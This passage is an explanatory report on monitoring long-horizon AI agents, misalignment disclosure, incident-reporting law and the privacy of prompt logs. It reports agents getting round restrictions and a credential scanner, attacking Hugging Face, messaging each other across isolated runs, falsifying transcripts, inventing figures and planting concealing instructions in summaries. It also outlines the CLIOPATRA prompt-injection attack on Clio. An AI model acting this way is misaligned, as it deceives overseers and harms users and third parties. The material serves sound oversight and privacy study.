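OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains that checks on individual actions weren't enough for a model designed to work unattended for long periods, because each step could look acceptable on its own. In one internal test, the company had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, so the model disguised the credential to evade the scanner.

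Checking every action separately also causes too many false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 63% of harmless 1,000-action runs at least once. A monitor with the same error rate that gives one verdict per run would wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless runs.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reviews its whole sequence of actions as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

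The evidence for the monitor is encouraging but limited. OpenAI gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behavior during the replay. Some of the misses also seem more serious than the label suggests. In one, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, which caused no harm only because it timed out. In another, it connected to machines under its user's account and tried to reach other employees' machines without a good reason. A severity score should reflect what an action could have done as well as what it did.

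A monitor also can't detect anything in runs it doesn't cover. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in evaluations. OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to training and evaluations of its frontier models, and it aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. According to its technical report, the current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI tested the monitor on an attack it had already studied in detail, so the result shows that the monitor can detect this kind of behavior but not how it would perform against a new kind.

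Even a complete record of one agent's actions may not reveal a group effort. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents contributed ideas or tested methods while others carried it out. The agents' use of shared storage was a stronger signal. Although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, more than 50 agents joined a message board and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of its first message. An alarm for any messages between isolated runs could work without interpreting their content.

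Logs also need to be protected from tampering by agents. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, usually to make it look as if they had run a different command. All the falsification it saw was small in scale. A company can check for this by comparing an agent's transcript with records the agent can't change, such as logs from separate network equipment.

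METR's findings have limits. Its team examined about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact non-public information, though METR didn't accept payment and stands by its conclusions.

OpenAI also offers monitoring to companies that build agents on its models. *Misalignment monitoring*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, explains that the system reviews reasoning and actions asynchronously and can stop a conversation. A flag means that someone should review the agent's actions. It doesn't establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent disobeyed its instructions, so a dashboard shouldn't count these flags as incidents.

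For its own research, OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. On 19 July, a pause within an hour of the 12:03 alert would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it would have come before the agents' deepest intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, between about 14:40 and 17:00.

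The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, unlike the decision of 27 June, which let the evaluation keep running. The drawback is that false alarms will interrupt harmless research. OpenAI should track how many pauses turn out to be unnecessary and how long they last, because staff who are constantly interrupted may start dismissing alerts too quickly.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

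On 16 September, the company published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports. OpenAI uses "misalignment" for behavior that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

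- Cases that are ready for disclosure should appear within 6 business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation should appear within 12 business days.
- Complex cases, including those that may require notice to third parties, have no fixed deadline.

Financial Express gives the discovery date of each of the first six cases, from which the delay before publication follows:

| Behavior | Discovered | Days to publication |
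|---|---|---|
| Agents shared files through public websites, although the task called for local files only | 16 April | 153 |
| Agents in separate training runs exchanged messages through an internal software store | 25 May | 114 |
| A model uploaded a file so that it could cite it as a source | 25 May | 114 |
| A model used an exposed access key without permission, then invented the figures it couldn't find | 25 May | 114 |
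| Models wrote instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes or misbehavior from users | 9 July | 69 |
| An unreleased model added unrelated instructions to its summaries | 9 August | 38 |

The summaries in the last two cases are notes that a model writes during a long task so that it can continue later. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries in the August case. According to CNA, the inserted text in one case included an instruction to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal cheating. A monitor that checks only an agent's final answer would miss this, so the log needs to include the summaries.

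The new deadlines would have been a great improvement for most of these cases, since 12 business days is just over two weeks. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (ITPro, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). Each new report will describe what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behavior, the scope of the investigation, open questions and planned remedies.

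OpenAI's commitment to timely reporting is weakest for the most serious incidents. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the track for large investigations, which has no deadline. Some flexibility is reasonable because publishing details before another company has repaired its systems could help attackers, but OpenAI could set a deadline for a brief first notice and publish the details later. It followed that order with Hugging Face, issuing a public notice on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) and a technical report in August.

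The six reports can't show how common misalignment is, because OpenAI's staff chose which cases to publish. OpenAI also warns against using them that way. A rise in the number of reports could mean worse behavior, better monitoring or a greater willingness to disclose. For readers to tell which, OpenAI would need to publish the number of cases employees flagged, the number it investigated and the number of agent runs it monitored.

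METR has compiled 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically and outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Outside review would help most with decisions not to disclose an incident, which companies currently make alone.

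### What the law requires

Three laws require developers of the most capable models to report incidents, and each defines a reportable incident more narrowly than OpenAI's framework defines misalignment.

| Law | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force for these models since August 2025 | death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | "without undue delay", to the European Commission's AI Office |
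| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | injury or death from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, to the state's Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | critical safety incidents, on a definition close to California's | 72 hours, to the state |

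The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets more precise deadlines for a first report. Companies that have signed it have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the other serious harms. They must then send updates until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

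Whether the Hugging Face attack counts as a reportable incident depends on how each set of rules defines one. The attack caused no known death or injury, so the most relevant category under California's law would be deception. That category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The falsified transcripts might count as such deception, and the exclusion for tests seems not to apply because ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception. Whether the attack showed a materially higher catastrophic risk is open to argument. Under the EU code, the attack would more plainly be a cybersecurity breach, but the AI Act may not cover it, because the Act mainly regulates models on the EU market and an internal research model drove most of the attack.

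The deadlines generally run from when the company discovers an incident, so slow detection alone doesn't cause it to miss them. If the Hugging Face attack were reportable under all three regimes and the deadlines were counted from 20 July, reports would be due by 23 July under New York's 72-hour limit, 25 July under the EU code and 4 August in California. If a regulator decided that OpenAI had discovered a reportable incident on 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken control of the software store, New York's deadline would have fallen on 8 July, before the attack on Hugging Face began.

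A dashboard can't decide whether a case is reportable, but it can supply most of what the lawyers and regulators will ask for:

- the model and version, and whether it was in training, evaluation, internal use or public service
- the start and end of the incident, or the best estimates
- the time of the first alert, and the time when a named person concluded that it was an incident
- the people or organisations affected, and the harm to each
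- the sequence of events, including any sign that the model deceived its developer
- earlier alerts and near misses involving the same behavior
- each step taken to contain the incident, and each notice sent

California requires a short report giving the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The EU code calls for much more detail, including the chain of events and an analysis of the cause. Both reports go to regulators. Data-protection law or a contract may also require a company to warn the organisation whose systems an agent entered, so the dashboard needs a separate deadline for each recipient.

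## Prompt logs: contents, access, retention and law

Incident investigators want the full text of every prompt and answer, but users may not want anyone to have it, because they often tell a model things they would tell few people.

Suppose a user of the invented service asks for help with an email to her manager. She needs another week on a project because her doctor changed her lithium dose after a bad month. Her colleague Daniel can't take over, since he is in a rehabilitation clinic and has told the office he is on holiday. She pastes in the unfinished script, which contains the password to the customer database, and adds that everything has to be ready before the company announces its merger on 3 March. The model writes a polite email of four sentences that mentions none of this, but the log now contains all of it:

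| Part of the message | Kind of information | Who could suffer if it leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium dose | health | the user |
| Rehabilitation clinic | health | Daniel, who never agreed to share it |
| Script | password | the employer and every customer in the database |
| Merger date | trade secret | the employer and its shareholders |

The message breaks no rule, but a reviewer may still read it. A filter could flag the lithium dose as a question about overdoses, or the script as an attempted break-in. The writing app, the cloud host and the model's developer may each have a copy, and Daniel doesn't know that these copies exist. If one leaked, his employer could change the password, but his medical history would stay exposed.

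### Why removing names doesn't make a log anonymous

Software could delete the password and replace "Daniel" with a placeholder. The merger date would still identify the company once the merger became public, and a colleague would know who had been on holiday that month.

Replacing the user's name with an account number helps even less, because the number links all the user's conversations. An average account on the invented service sends 300 requests in 30 days, and a few of them will probably mention a town, a job or a relative. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with numbers instead of names. Within days, New York Times reporters identified one user, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches.

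Disconnecting chats from users' accounts can prevent users from deleting them later. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that Google disconnects chats from accounts before it sends them to outside reviewers. If a user later deletes her history, Google doesn't delete the reviewed copies, because they are no longer connected to her account. It can keep them for up to three years, including any identifying details that remain in the text.

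### Three levels of record

A company doesn't need the full text for every safety task. It can keep totals only, individual decisions linked to an account, or everything:

| Record | What it contains | What it allows | What fails without more detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | blocks per hour, by policy, language and version | detecting outages and sudden changes in the block rate | finding repeat offenders, linking accounts, handling appeals |
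| Decisions | time, account identifier, score, decision, policy version | finding repeat offenders, comparing a filter with a judge, measuring delays | checking whether a flag was right, finding missed violations, recognising a shared template |
| Full text | prompts, answers and tool calls | audits, appeals, investigations, testing a new filter on old traffic | finding harm that happens outside the conversation |

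Counts, decision records and prompt text give different information about the 400 trainees in the fraud-awareness course. Their 12 flags are too few to stand out in the day's total of 10,949. The decision records show 12 accounts with one flag each, which is unremarkable unless the accounts also share a payment card or network address. Only the text shows that all 400 used the same template and were learning to recognise fraud.

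Decision records are also sensitive. A high self-harm score next to an account identifier is a guess about someone's health, even if the company has deleted the conversation. Grouping conversations by topic doesn't necessarily remove the identifier. For example, Anthropic's staff can trace Clio's safety groups back to accounts.

### How long providers keep conversations

The next table compares the rules of four providers. The figures for developers using OpenAI's models come from OpenAI's documentation, and those for Claude's consumer plans come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets out separate rules for businesses that use its most capable models.

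| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or reviewed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for developers | up to 30 days | longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm |
| Anthropic, consumer plans | until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 years |
| Anthropic, most capable models for businesses | at least 30 days | longer during a safety investigation |
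| Google, Gemini apps | 18 months by default, 72 hours if the user turns off saved activity | up to 3 years after human review |
| Microsoft, Azure | up to 30 days | – |

Microsoft's figure is the least certain because it comes from a February 2025 answer on the company's public support forum, and its current privacy page for these models gives no retention period.

Some users agree to longer storage. If consumers let Anthropic train on their chats, the company may keep them for up to five years in a form it describes as de-identified. Gemini users who send feedback may also send their last 24 hours of chats, which Google can keep for up to three years.

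If violations are rare, keeping flagged conversations for a long time mostly affects innocent people. If the invented service kept every blocked request for two years, its archive would grow to about 8 million requests, of which 7.3 million would be harmless. The company could avoid most of this retention by deleting each request's text once a second check or a reviewer had cleared it.

Anthropic can keep scores for up to seven years but the conversations behind them for only two, and it applies the same limits to its commercial products. For up to five years, the company could therefore hold a score indicating that someone probably broke the rules, with the conversation already deleted. If the user disputed the score, neither side would have the conversation as evidence.

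### Who may read them

At most of these companies, people usually read a conversation because an automated system has flagged it. Microsoft's reviewers may open only conversations that its monitoring system has flagged or that are part of a potentially abusive pattern. They look up individual requests by number on secure workstations, and a manager has to approve their access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers also work there.

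Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes similar limits for business customers. By default, none of the company's staff can read the conversations. If a conversation is flagged, a small group of approved reviewers may get access to it, and software records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

OpenAI's reviewers also start from flagged ChatGPT conversations. Google's reviewers read a broader selection of chats, including some chosen to judge the quality of the answers. Turning off saved activity stops this quality review for future chats unless the user sends feedback, but people may still read those chats for safety. Google warns users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

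### Zero data retention

Zero data retention is a contract under which a provider doesn't keep a business customer's prompts and answers after processing them. OpenAI also offers "modified abuse monitoring", which keeps content out of its abuse logs but lets some features store it for other purposes. Customers need OpenAI's approval for either arrangement, and they become responsible for making sure their users follow the rules.

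OpenAI's zero data retention has exceptions. The company keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that people can review them and it can meet its legal duty to report them. Features such as file uploads and batch processing aren't eligible for zero retention because they need storage. OpenAI may also keep encrypted data derived from a prompt for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests.

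Under its version of this contract, Microsoft doesn't store prompts for human review or let people read them, but its software may still check each one as it arrives. Customers can confirm in their Azure settings that content logging is off. Microsoft warns that it may detect abuse less accurately without human review. If the software finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access and may ask them to accept human review to reduce the risk of further restrictions.

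### The blind spot

A provider that deletes each conversation immediately can't compare it with later ones, so it will miss attacks split across several conversations or accounts.

The exemption also distorts estimates for the whole service. Suppose customers with zero data retention send 20% of the invented service's traffic, and on a normal day the filter misses 100 violations, 20 of them in exempt traffic. If attackers discover that nobody can audit this traffic and the 20 become 200, the true total rises to 280. The auditors still find evidence of 80 missed violations in the remaining traffic, so they scale that up and estimate 100 for the whole service.

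According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some recent misuse involved attackers using credentials stolen from businesses. The company finds this kind of misuse difficult to detect if it can't monitor traffic for abnormal behavior.

For these reasons, Anthropic made 30-day retention a condition of using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, even for businesses that had zero data retention on older models. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. But an account with almost 300 blocked requests in an afternoon would stand out in the decision records, even without the prompt text. The text becomes much more important if the attacker sends each variation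 from a different account.

Anthropic had predicted in a risk report that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", as quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. OpenAI responded on 19 August with a competing offer, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Its new Private Safety Processing system looks for patterns across related conversations without giving OpenAI's staff access to them. In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a similar system designed with more than 100 customers.

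| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's with keys that the customer controls | in the customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses |
| What the software examines | related conversations | a moving window of recent traffic |
| Who investigates a flag | the customer, who receives the full alert | the customer |
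| What the provider's staff see | the alert's category and severity | no human review by Anthropic is necessary |

Both systems narrow the blind spot but rely heavily on the customer. A bank has good reason to investigate an employee who misuses a model, but a front company set up by attackers doesn't, and a detailed alert could even help it avoid detection. The provider can still restrict the account, but its staff can't check whether the alert was right without the text. OpenAI lets customers share the relevant text if they want to appeal.

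Neither announcement explains whether the software can compare traffic between customers. If it can't, a campaign spread across 40 business customers could look like 40 small, unrelated projects. Outsiders also had little to check at first. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported that OpenAI had not yet published the technical details and planned to release them in September.

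OpenAI has also reserved the right to limit the exemption in two ways. With notice, it can make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer and store that customer's conversations in encrypted form, without human review unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can keep the conversations that its classifiers flag and have people read them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's preview with Anthropic's retention rule, but OpenAI's current documentation allows it to impose a similar rule.

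Until its new system is ready, Anthropic is letting eligible businesses use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Filters still check every request, but this reopens the gap that the June rule was meant to close. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. The June rule still applies to subscribers who aren't enterprise customers.

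### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. It still applies after a company replaces names with codes if the company can work out who the people are.

Two of its principles limit what goes into a log and what happens to it afterwards. Data minimisation means a company may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. The invented service can't justify storing full text to chart its block rate, because counts are enough. Purpose limitation means a company has to state why it collects data and can't later use the data for an incompatible purpose. If the service keeps prompts to detect fraud, it can't simply hand them to its advertising team.

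Every use also needs a legal basis. For safety monitoring, companies often rely on legitimate interest, which involves three questions:

- Is the company's aim lawful and real? Preventing fraud or attacks usually qualifies.
- Is the processing necessary? It isn't if a less intrusive method would work as well.
- Do the interests and rights of the people concerned outweigh the company's aim? Their reasonable expectations matter here, and children get extra weight.

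Google, for example, cites legitimate interests as its legal basis both for detecting fraud, abuse and security risks in Gemini and for improving its products, so it can process the same chat for both purposes. The balance between Google's interests and the user's privacy may differ for each purpose, because stopping an attack is a stronger reason to read someone's chat than improving the style of an answer. Users have a right to object to processing on this basis, and Google must then stop unless it has compelling grounds.

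The GDPR forbids companies to process sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless a specific exception applies. Legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions. Explicit consent is, but if a user's prompt mentions her lithium dose and another person's stay in a clinic, her consent wouldn't cover the other person's data. Another exception covers substantial public interest, but it requires a basis in EU or national law.

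In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a Meta case that the ban can cover an entire dataset if a company collects sensitive and ordinary items together and can't separate them. On a strict reading, almost any large prompt log would fall under the ban. How far that reading applies to safety monitoring is unsettled. A company is in a better legal position if its software removes medical details before storage, but a self-harm monitor needs those details.

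### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The GDPR pushes companies to limit the data they keep, but the EU AI Act will require some of them to keep more. Under the Act, high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and education, must automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor how the systems work. An ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk merely because people discuss their health with it.

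The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, and the organisations that use them, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If an employer used such a system to rank job applicants, the log might contain the time, the model version, a reference number for each applicant, the score, and the name of the person who accepted or changed the ranking. The Act does not generally require logs to include the full text of every prompt.

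A zero data retention contract wouldn't excuse the employer from this duty. It only stops the model's provider from keeping the data, so the employer would have to store its own records.

These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them.

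### The New York Times case

A court can order a provider to keep chats it promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence that it reproduced their articles. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

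On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, but it now had to keep them indefinitely, even when users had deleted them for privacy. The order covered consumer accounts and most developers, but not developers with zero data retention, whose conversations OpenAI had never stored. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

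The general duty ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved in October. OpenAI could return to its usual deletion schedule, but it still had to keep the data it had already saved.

The publishers also wanted to examine conversations. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case. Wang replied that the removal of personal details and the court's confidentiality rules gave users enough protection, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

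The sample came from December 2022 to November 2024, so it consisted of conversations that OpenAI had stored in the ordinary way, not deleted chats kept because of the preservation order. If OpenAI's 99.99% figure is right, the publishers' lawyers received about 2,000 relevant chats and nearly 20 million irrelevant ones. Confidentiality rules limit who may see the chats. Even with names and addresses removed, the invented user's message would still include Daniel's clinic and the merger date.

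### The argument for reading private conversations

Companies that let people read flagged conversations rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Some users will plan serious harm with a model's help or reveal such plans to it, and the company can foresee this.
2. Human review finds some of these users in time to prevent the harm.
3. Nothing less intrusive would work as well.
4. The harm that review prevents is greater than the harm it causes.

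Published cases of fraud, hacking and planned violence leave little doubt that serious misuse is foreseeable among millions of users, which supports having some monitoring system. Predicting which user will cause harm is much harder, so these cases don't justify reading a particular person's chats without a specific reason.

There is less evidence that review prevents harm. Investigators have closed down influence campaigns and fraudulent networks, often after reading what the accounts wrote. For violence, the public evidence consists of a few anecdotes, with no success rate. Review can prevent harm only if someone acts on the danger it identifies, as the Tumbler Ridge case shows. A fair test would compare outcomes in similar cases with and without human review, but no provider has published one.

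The premise about less intrusive methods is the most disputed. Blocking an answer, showing a crisis hotline or sending the conversation to a stricter model does not require a person to read the conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer large customers monitoring without routine review by OpenAI or Anthropic staff, so the companies evidently think this approach can be safe enough for some users.

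The same system may not work for consumers. When a bank employee triggers an alert, the bank's security team can read the conversation, but a person using ChatGPT at home has no security team, and sending them the alert would defeat its purpose. The case for review by the provider is therefore stronger for consumers, although they have less power than businesses to negotiate the terms. That case is weaker for suicidal users than for users who threaten others, because a suicidal user may accept help offered in the conversation.

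Several kinds of harm count against review:

After its second automated check, the invented service sends reviewers 500 harmless requests a day. If these came from random accounts, about one account in six would have a harmless request read within a year. But reviewers would probably see requests from the same nurses, novelists and security researchers repeatedly. Most would never know their requests had been read, but a few could lose their accounts or be visited by the police because a reviewer misunderstood a story.

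People who know that strangers may read their chatbot messages could stop writing about abuse, addiction or suicidal thoughts. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Americans learned of mass surveillance in 2013. This evidence is indirect because it concerns a government and an encyclopedia, but the same fear could affect chatbot users. If it did, a dashboard would show fewer flagged conversations about self-harm, and the harm would look like progress.

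Once a prompt log exists, other people will find uses for it. Product teams may want it for training, police may demand it, and opponents in a lawsuit may obtain it, as the publishers did. A promise to use the log only for safety restricts the company, but a court can still order the company to hand it over.

**Theft.** The invented service receives 300 million requests in 30 days. If one in 10,000 contains a working password, a stolen 30-day log would hold 30,000 passwords. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys.

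Reading every conversation would fail the necessity test and probably the proportionality test. Review is much easier to justify when it follows a specific flag, concerns a serious harm and comes after an automated check has removed most mistaken flags. Even then, the company can't know whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks unless it measures both.

### Safeguards and their limits

Providers use several safeguards to reduce these costs, and each leaves a gap:

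| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Limited roles | casual browsing by staff | misuse by an authorised reviewer, or managers who later widen the rules |
| Recorded access | secret or undetected reading | the reading itself, or a photograph of the screen |
| Short retention | theft and reuse of old conversations | copies made before deletion, or a court order to stop deleting |
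| Separate keys | reading by someone who steals only the stored files | access while the software has the text decrypted, or misuse by whoever holds the keys |

Short retention can also make attacks harder to investigate. If a tip arrives 45 days after an attack, a 30-day log no longer contains the conversation unless something flagged it at the time. The company could keep decision records longer than the text, which would at least show which accounts were active. It would need to delete those records too, before they become accusations that nobody can verify.

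Recording access to conversations helps only if someone checks the records. An auditor outside the review team can match each opened conversation to the case that justified opening it. If a reviewer opens 60 conversations in a day but has only 45 assigned cases, the other 15 need an explanation.

The safety dashboard should show privacy figures alongside the number of violations, such as how many conversations staff opened, how many they opened without a matching flag, how many are stored past their deletion date, and how many staff read for each confirmed violation. At the invented service, reviewers normally read about 1.6 requests per confirmed violation. If the second check passed half of the filter's wrongly flagged requests to reviewers instead of 5%, they would read 6.8, and most of the extra reading would invade the privacy of people who had done nothing wrong.

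## Monitoring with less access to individual conversations

A company can do some of its safety monitoring without letting staff open conversations. It can remove details before it stores a record, or show analysts groups and totals in place of messages. There are five main methods, and companies often combine them:

| Method | What it hides | From whom | Safety signal it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
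| Redaction before storage | names, passwords, card numbers | anyone who later opens or steals the log | whom a scam or threat was aimed at |
| Keyed hashes | account names, payment cards | analysts who don't have the key | near-matches between accounts, long histories |
| Minimum group sizes | rare topics, small groups | readers of the results | small campaigns, lone offenders |
| Summaries written by a model | exact wording | analysts who see only the summaries | shared templates, coded language |
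| Differential privacy | whether one record is in the data | anyone who sees the results | small groups, new topics |

All five leave the original text readable to the software that first processes it.

### Redaction and keyed hashes

Redaction software looks for details such as names and card numbers and replaces them with placeholders. The live filter can run before redaction, so blocking isn't affected, but investigations become harder. Suppose 40 accounts ask a service to help find a woman's home address. If the log contains "[NAME]" each time, an investigator can't tell whether the accounts are looking for 40 different women or harassing the same one.

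Redaction also misses some personal details. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) gave language models 100 synthetic medical chats to summarise, using the published instructions of Anthropic's Clio, which tell the model to leave out personal information. Claude Haiku 3 kept the patient's disease in 49% of cases, the gender in 53% and the age in 22%. The instructions mention names and addresses but not diseases, so a model could follow them exactly and still leave enough for a friend to recognise the patient.

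A keyed hash replaces an account name, such as an email address, with a code calculated from the name and a secret key. The same account always gets the same code, so analysts can count its flags without knowing whose it is. An ordinary hash has no key, so anyone with a list of email addresses can calculate the codes and look for matches. Neither kind hides a name that appears in the conversation, and whoever holds the key can still identify the account.

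An analyst can use hashes to tell whether two identifiers are the same, but not whether they are similar. Accounts registered as anna.k01, anna.k02 and anna.k03 get unrelated hashes, and so do neighbouring network addresses. The analyst therefore loses two common signs that someone created accounts in bulk, unless software compares the identifiers before hashing them and records which ones are similar.

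Changing the key every month limits how much history a thief could piece together from a stolen log. It also splits up the history of an abusive account, so an account with one flag a week for twelve weeks would look like three accounts with about four flags each.

### Minimum group sizes

A minimum group size hides any result that comes from too few people. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI publishes results from its usage research only when they combine data from at least 100 users. The minimum has to apply to accounts as well as conversations, because otherwise one busy account could meet it alone.

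Readers can still use published figures to work out what was withheld under the minimum. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The remaining conversation must show high frustration, even if the company left that category out. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it exposes something about an identifiable person or group.

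A minimum number of accounts can hide misuse from safety teams. A minimum of 100, for example, would have hidden both the 29 accounts behind the fake news in Bangladesh and the single account that wrote political posts in Kenya.

### Clio's privacy layers

Clio combines a minimum group size with summaries written by models. It has four layers of protection:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private information.
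2. Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations.
3. A model describes each remaining group, again without private information.
4. Another model, the auditor, removes any description that still contains some.

Tamkin and colleagues measured the effect on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by having the auditor grade the text at three stages. A grade of 1 means that the text could identify a person, 2 that it could identify a specific organisation or community, and 3 that it might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. They counted grades 1 and 2 as private information:

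| Stage | Share with private information |
|---|---|
| Original conversations | about 10% |
| Summaries of single conversations | about 1.5% |
| Descriptions of groups | none |

The summaries leave out most of the private information, but they still need protection. If 1.5% of summaries contained private information, the invented service, with 2 million conversations a day, would produce 30,000 such summaries daily.

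The result for group descriptions depends on the auditor's accuracy. In a test on 1,237 examples, the auditor was right 98% of the time. Tamkin and colleagues made the private examples by adding invented details, such as names and addresses, to harmless descriptions. The test is good evidence that the auditor notices obvious identifiers, but weaker evidence that it notices when several ordinary details together point to one person. Any errors it makes would also affect the table, because the same auditor supplied the grades.

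Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies that three outside research groups did with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Each study was based on about 250,000 conversations. Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. The specialists identified nobody, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

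This is stronger evidence than the auditor's grades, because people were trying to break the protections. It covers only research results, which Anthropic's staff had also checked by hand, and not the company's internal use of the tool.

### Clio in safety investigations

Anthropic switches off both the minimum group sizes and the auditor in safety investigations, where authorised staff can trace Clio's groups back to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues explain that the company needs this to find and act against users who break its rules. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls the safety tool "a different version of Clio".

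The finding that no group description contained private information doesn't apply to safety use, where a group may consist of one account and no auditor checks its description.

In research, "privacy-preserving" means that people who see the results shouldn't be able to tell whose conversations they came from, but in a safety investigation it can only mean that fewer people read fewer conversations. That reduction is still useful. If staff at the invented service reviewed 5,000 group descriptions, picked the 10 most suspicious and read 30 conversations from each, they would read 300 conversations out of 2 million. However, the users in those 10 groups would have no anonymity. A company that uses the term for both kinds of protection should explain which one it means.

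The two uses are also connected, because Anthropic passes the group results to its Safeguards team when a research study finds violations. Those results don't identify accounts, so the team would need other records to act on them.

### CLIOPATRA: extracting a diagnosis from group summaries

Annamalai and colleagues showed that an attacker can turn Clio's minimum group size against it. Their attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's disease:

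1. The attacker sends conversations that mention the known details, so that Clio is likely to group them with the target's conversation.
2. Hidden instructions in these conversations tell Clio's models to include the disease in the group's description.
3. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker sends 49 conversations. The group then appears in the results only if the target's conversation has joined it.
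4. The attacker searches the published descriptions for the known details and reads off the disease.

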